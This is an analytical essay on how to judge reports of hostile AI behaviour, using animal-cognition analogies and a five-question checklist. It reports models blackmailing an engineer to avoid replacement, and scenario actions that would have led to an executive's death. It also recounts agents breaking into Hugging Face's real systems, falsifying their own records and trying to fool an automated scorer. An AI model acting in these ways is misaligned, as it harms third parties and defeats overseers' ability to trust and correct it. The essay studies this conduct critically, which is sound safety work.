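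Summerfield and colleagues suggest that researchers' own hopes and fears make these mistakes more likely. The Gardners wanted Washoe to talk. Many people who study scheming already believe that AI may soon be very dangerous, and they form a small community whose members often write papers together. This is a reason to check their results carefully, though it doesn't show that any of them are wrong. The same applies to a company that hopes to find its own model harmless.

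### Replies to the argument

Harmful behaviour matters whatever causes it. If a program with access to your email sends your colleague a threat, the colleague has received a threat, whether the program wanted something or was completing a pattern. An engineer deciding whether to release the program needs to know how often it would do this, and can leave questions about its state of mind to others.

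Summerfield and colleagues accept that a model that can do harm is a risk even if it has no tendency to do so unprompted. But they think the risk is much smaller, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. This is true, but less reassuring about real models, which may follow one instruction by breaking another.

Another reply is that anecdotes are enough for some purposes. One clear case of a model copying itself to another computer would prove that it can, just as one talking chimpanzee would have been enough for the Gardners. Summerfield and colleagues answer with the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. She may be a cheat or have made one mistake, and we have to see whether she keeps doing it. Their answer works for claims about what a system tends to do, but a single anecdote can still show what a system can do if the anecdote is accurate and the system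 had no hidden help.

AI researchers also have evidence that Terrace lacked, because many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Some of these chains of thought describe a plan to deceive, but they are not a reliable record of what produced the answer. In one set of experiments, researchers gave models a hint that often changed their answers, and the models mentioned the hint in only 20% to 30% of cases. A chain of thought that describes a plan is therefore good evidence that something unusual is happening, but weaker evidence that the plan caused the act.

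Summerfield and colleagues concede that chimpanzees are a poor comparison in one respect, because their abilities stay much the same from year to year while AI systems improve every few months. An AI study with every possible control might come out after the system it tested was obsolete. They still think the field has favoured speed too much.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario. According to the description, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model had access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

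Anthropic followed this in June with a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several companies. In one version, the model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. Its goal conflicted with the company's new plans, and an executive was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

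These rates come from running one carefully built story many times, so they show how reliably a model responds to that story. As Summerfield and colleagues point out, Anthropic admits in its supplementary material that the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. In an even more extreme version, most models took actions that would have led to the executive's death. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic itself called this version "extremely contrived".

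Blackmail almost disappeared in the study's control condition, where the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals. Something about the threat or the conflict therefore contributed to the blackmail, and the models were not sending threats at random or just because they had read about an affair.

The threat could have mattered in two ways. The models may have been protecting themselves in order to reach their goal, as the instrumental convergence thesis would predict, or they may have been playing a part. Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor who can convincingly play a gangster. His willingness to break a rival's legs on stage tells us little about what he wants or how he behaves at home. In a story where a doomed machine learns a secret about the person getting rid of it, blackmail is the obvious next scene, and models have been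 trained on many such stories. Without the threat, the machine has no reason for blackmail and the story no longer leads to it, so both explanations predict the result of the control.

Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was a test. The model used blackmail in 55.1% of the cases where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. If it had only been acting out a story, we might have expected more blackmail when it recognised the scenario as fiction. But the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, and it may have behaved well when it thought it was being tested because it had learned that testers reward good behaviour. The result makes the actor comparison less convincing, but it does not prove that the model wanted to survive.

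A better experiment would keep the threat of shutdown without hinting at blackmail. The researchers could hide the evidence of the affair among hundreds of unrelated emails, offer several honest ways to delay the shutdown, and see whether the model still chose blackmail. They could also ask the model to advise a different system in the same position. If it recommended blackmail as often as it chose blackmail for itself, self-preservation would be a poor explanation.

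The study shows that the models were competent enough to connect facts from different emails, identify who had power over a decision and write a message likely to influence him. It also shows that a threat and a conflict can set off harmful acts in these models, but it doesn't settle their motive, since they could have been pursuing a goal or continuing a story. Even if the model is like an actor playing a part, an actor knows when he has left the stage. Anyone who uses such a model should bear in mind that if it plays a blackmailer with a real email account, it sends real threats.

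### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a test of computer security skills joined in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in was not part of a fictional scenario written for them, and the target was real.

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of what individual agents thought and did. The agents were told that they had to solve each task in one particular way and that any other solution would fail. But perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks could not be solved that way, which the test's designers had not intended. An agent given one of these tasks could pass only by cheating.

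The agents believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 showed signs of interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and the solutions or records were the main motive for roughly 30%. METR concluded that the agents were more interested in understanding how they were being scored than in stealing answers.

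These figures are rough. METR had too much material to read, so it had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the motives and did not check the classifications in detail. About 5% of the agents in the break-in were copies of Sol. METR also noticed that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made its summaries too charitable.

The agents' reasoning contained few signs that they wanted to harm or control people. Many tried to falsify the records of their own actions, but in the cases METR saw, they wanted to deceive the scorer and seldom wrote about hiding anything from humans. They still knew they were doing something they shouldn't. One noted that the break-in was outside its task and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. METR found no agent that tried to alert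 a person.

One of the investigators described the incident on the blog Planned Obsolescence as a major warning shot. When the Effective Altruism Forum republished the post, a reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator helped it do so. This fits most of what METR found, but not the agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, sometimes after other agents had pressured them. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which might explain this. If the agents were strongly driven to pass the test and had also been trained to help, that would explain most of their behaviour without assuming that they wanted power.

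The incident is much better evidence of competence than the blackmail study. The agents worked for days, divided up the work and met obstacles that nobody had prepared for them. They also corrected some of their mistakes. For example, when their environments kept resetting, some agents blamed a shortage of memory, then abandoned the idea after others reported resets with no shortage. But OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and a discovery by one could spread to hundreds, so the group's success is weaker evidence of what a single agent can do.

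The agents were also badly wrong about whether they needed to deceive anyone. They already had answers that would have earned full marks, and OpenAI had not switched on the check they expected, so they spent days trying to deceive a reader who didn't exist. An agent can carry out a plan skilfully and still have a poor understanding of whether the plan is needed.

The motive matters for predicting what such agents will do next, even though it made no difference to the damage Hugging Face suffered. An agent seeking control might be dangerous in any job, but one seeking a passing score is most dangerous when it can't get the score honestly. Removing impossible tasks would help with the second kind of agent but do little about the first.

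### An ordered check

The mistakes made with animals and machines suggest five questions for anyone who hears of a hostile act by an AI system:

1. **What was the system told to do?** This includes its goal, any pressure in the instructions, and messages from other people or agents.
2. **Does it do the same without the cue?** The tester removes whatever might have prompted the act and leaves everything else unchanged.
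3. **How often does it do it?** The answer should count every trial, including the uneventful ones.
4. **What simpler account fits?** The account has to explain what happened both with the cue and without it.
5. **Who chose the words that describe it?** "Blackmail", "refusal" and "scheming" may come from the system's output, from the researchers or from a headline.

The order matters because each answer depends on earlier ones. A tester can't remove the cue until she has read the instructions, and a rate of 80% means little until she knows the rate without the cue. A simpler account is also more useful if it predicts something new. For example, putting glass in front of the lamp would show that a simple mechanism produces the vehicle's seemingly aggressive attack.

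| Question | Blackmail study | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| What was it told to do? | Pursue a goal, in a story that supplied a threat and a secret | Solve a task in one permitted way; other agents later sent requests |
| Does it do the same without the cue? | Hardly ever, without the threat and the conflict | Not tested; the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks |
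| How often? | 79% to 96% for four models, in one scenario | Over 90% of one group, but a small share of all agents |
| What simpler account fits? | Continuing a familiar story | Trying hard to pass, with a trained habit of helping |
| Who chose the words? | Mostly Anthropic and the press | METR, the model that sorted the records, and the agents |

The share of agents that joined the break-in depends heavily on which agents we count. Of the 533 that had been in contact with other agents for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% took part, which suggests that agents readily joined once they had met others who were cheating. But if OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, the 700 that took part were at most 3.5% of the total, which is closer to the chance that an agent chosen at random would end up taking part.

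Some causes can't be found by watching behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR's investigation of the break-in covered neither question. Answering them would require access to the training records and new experiments on the same model, but OpenAI withdrew the main model from use after the incident.

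The last question is about the report's wording. The observer can start by rewriting the report without words that assume a motive. "The model blackmailed an engineer to save itself" becomes "the model wrote a message threatening to reveal an affair unless the engineer cancelled its replacement", which is just as alarming. In the break-in, some of the most human words came from the agents themselves, which wrote of "sacrifice" and of helping their "peers". Those words don't settle why the agents acted, because the agents learned them from people, who use them to explain their own actions.
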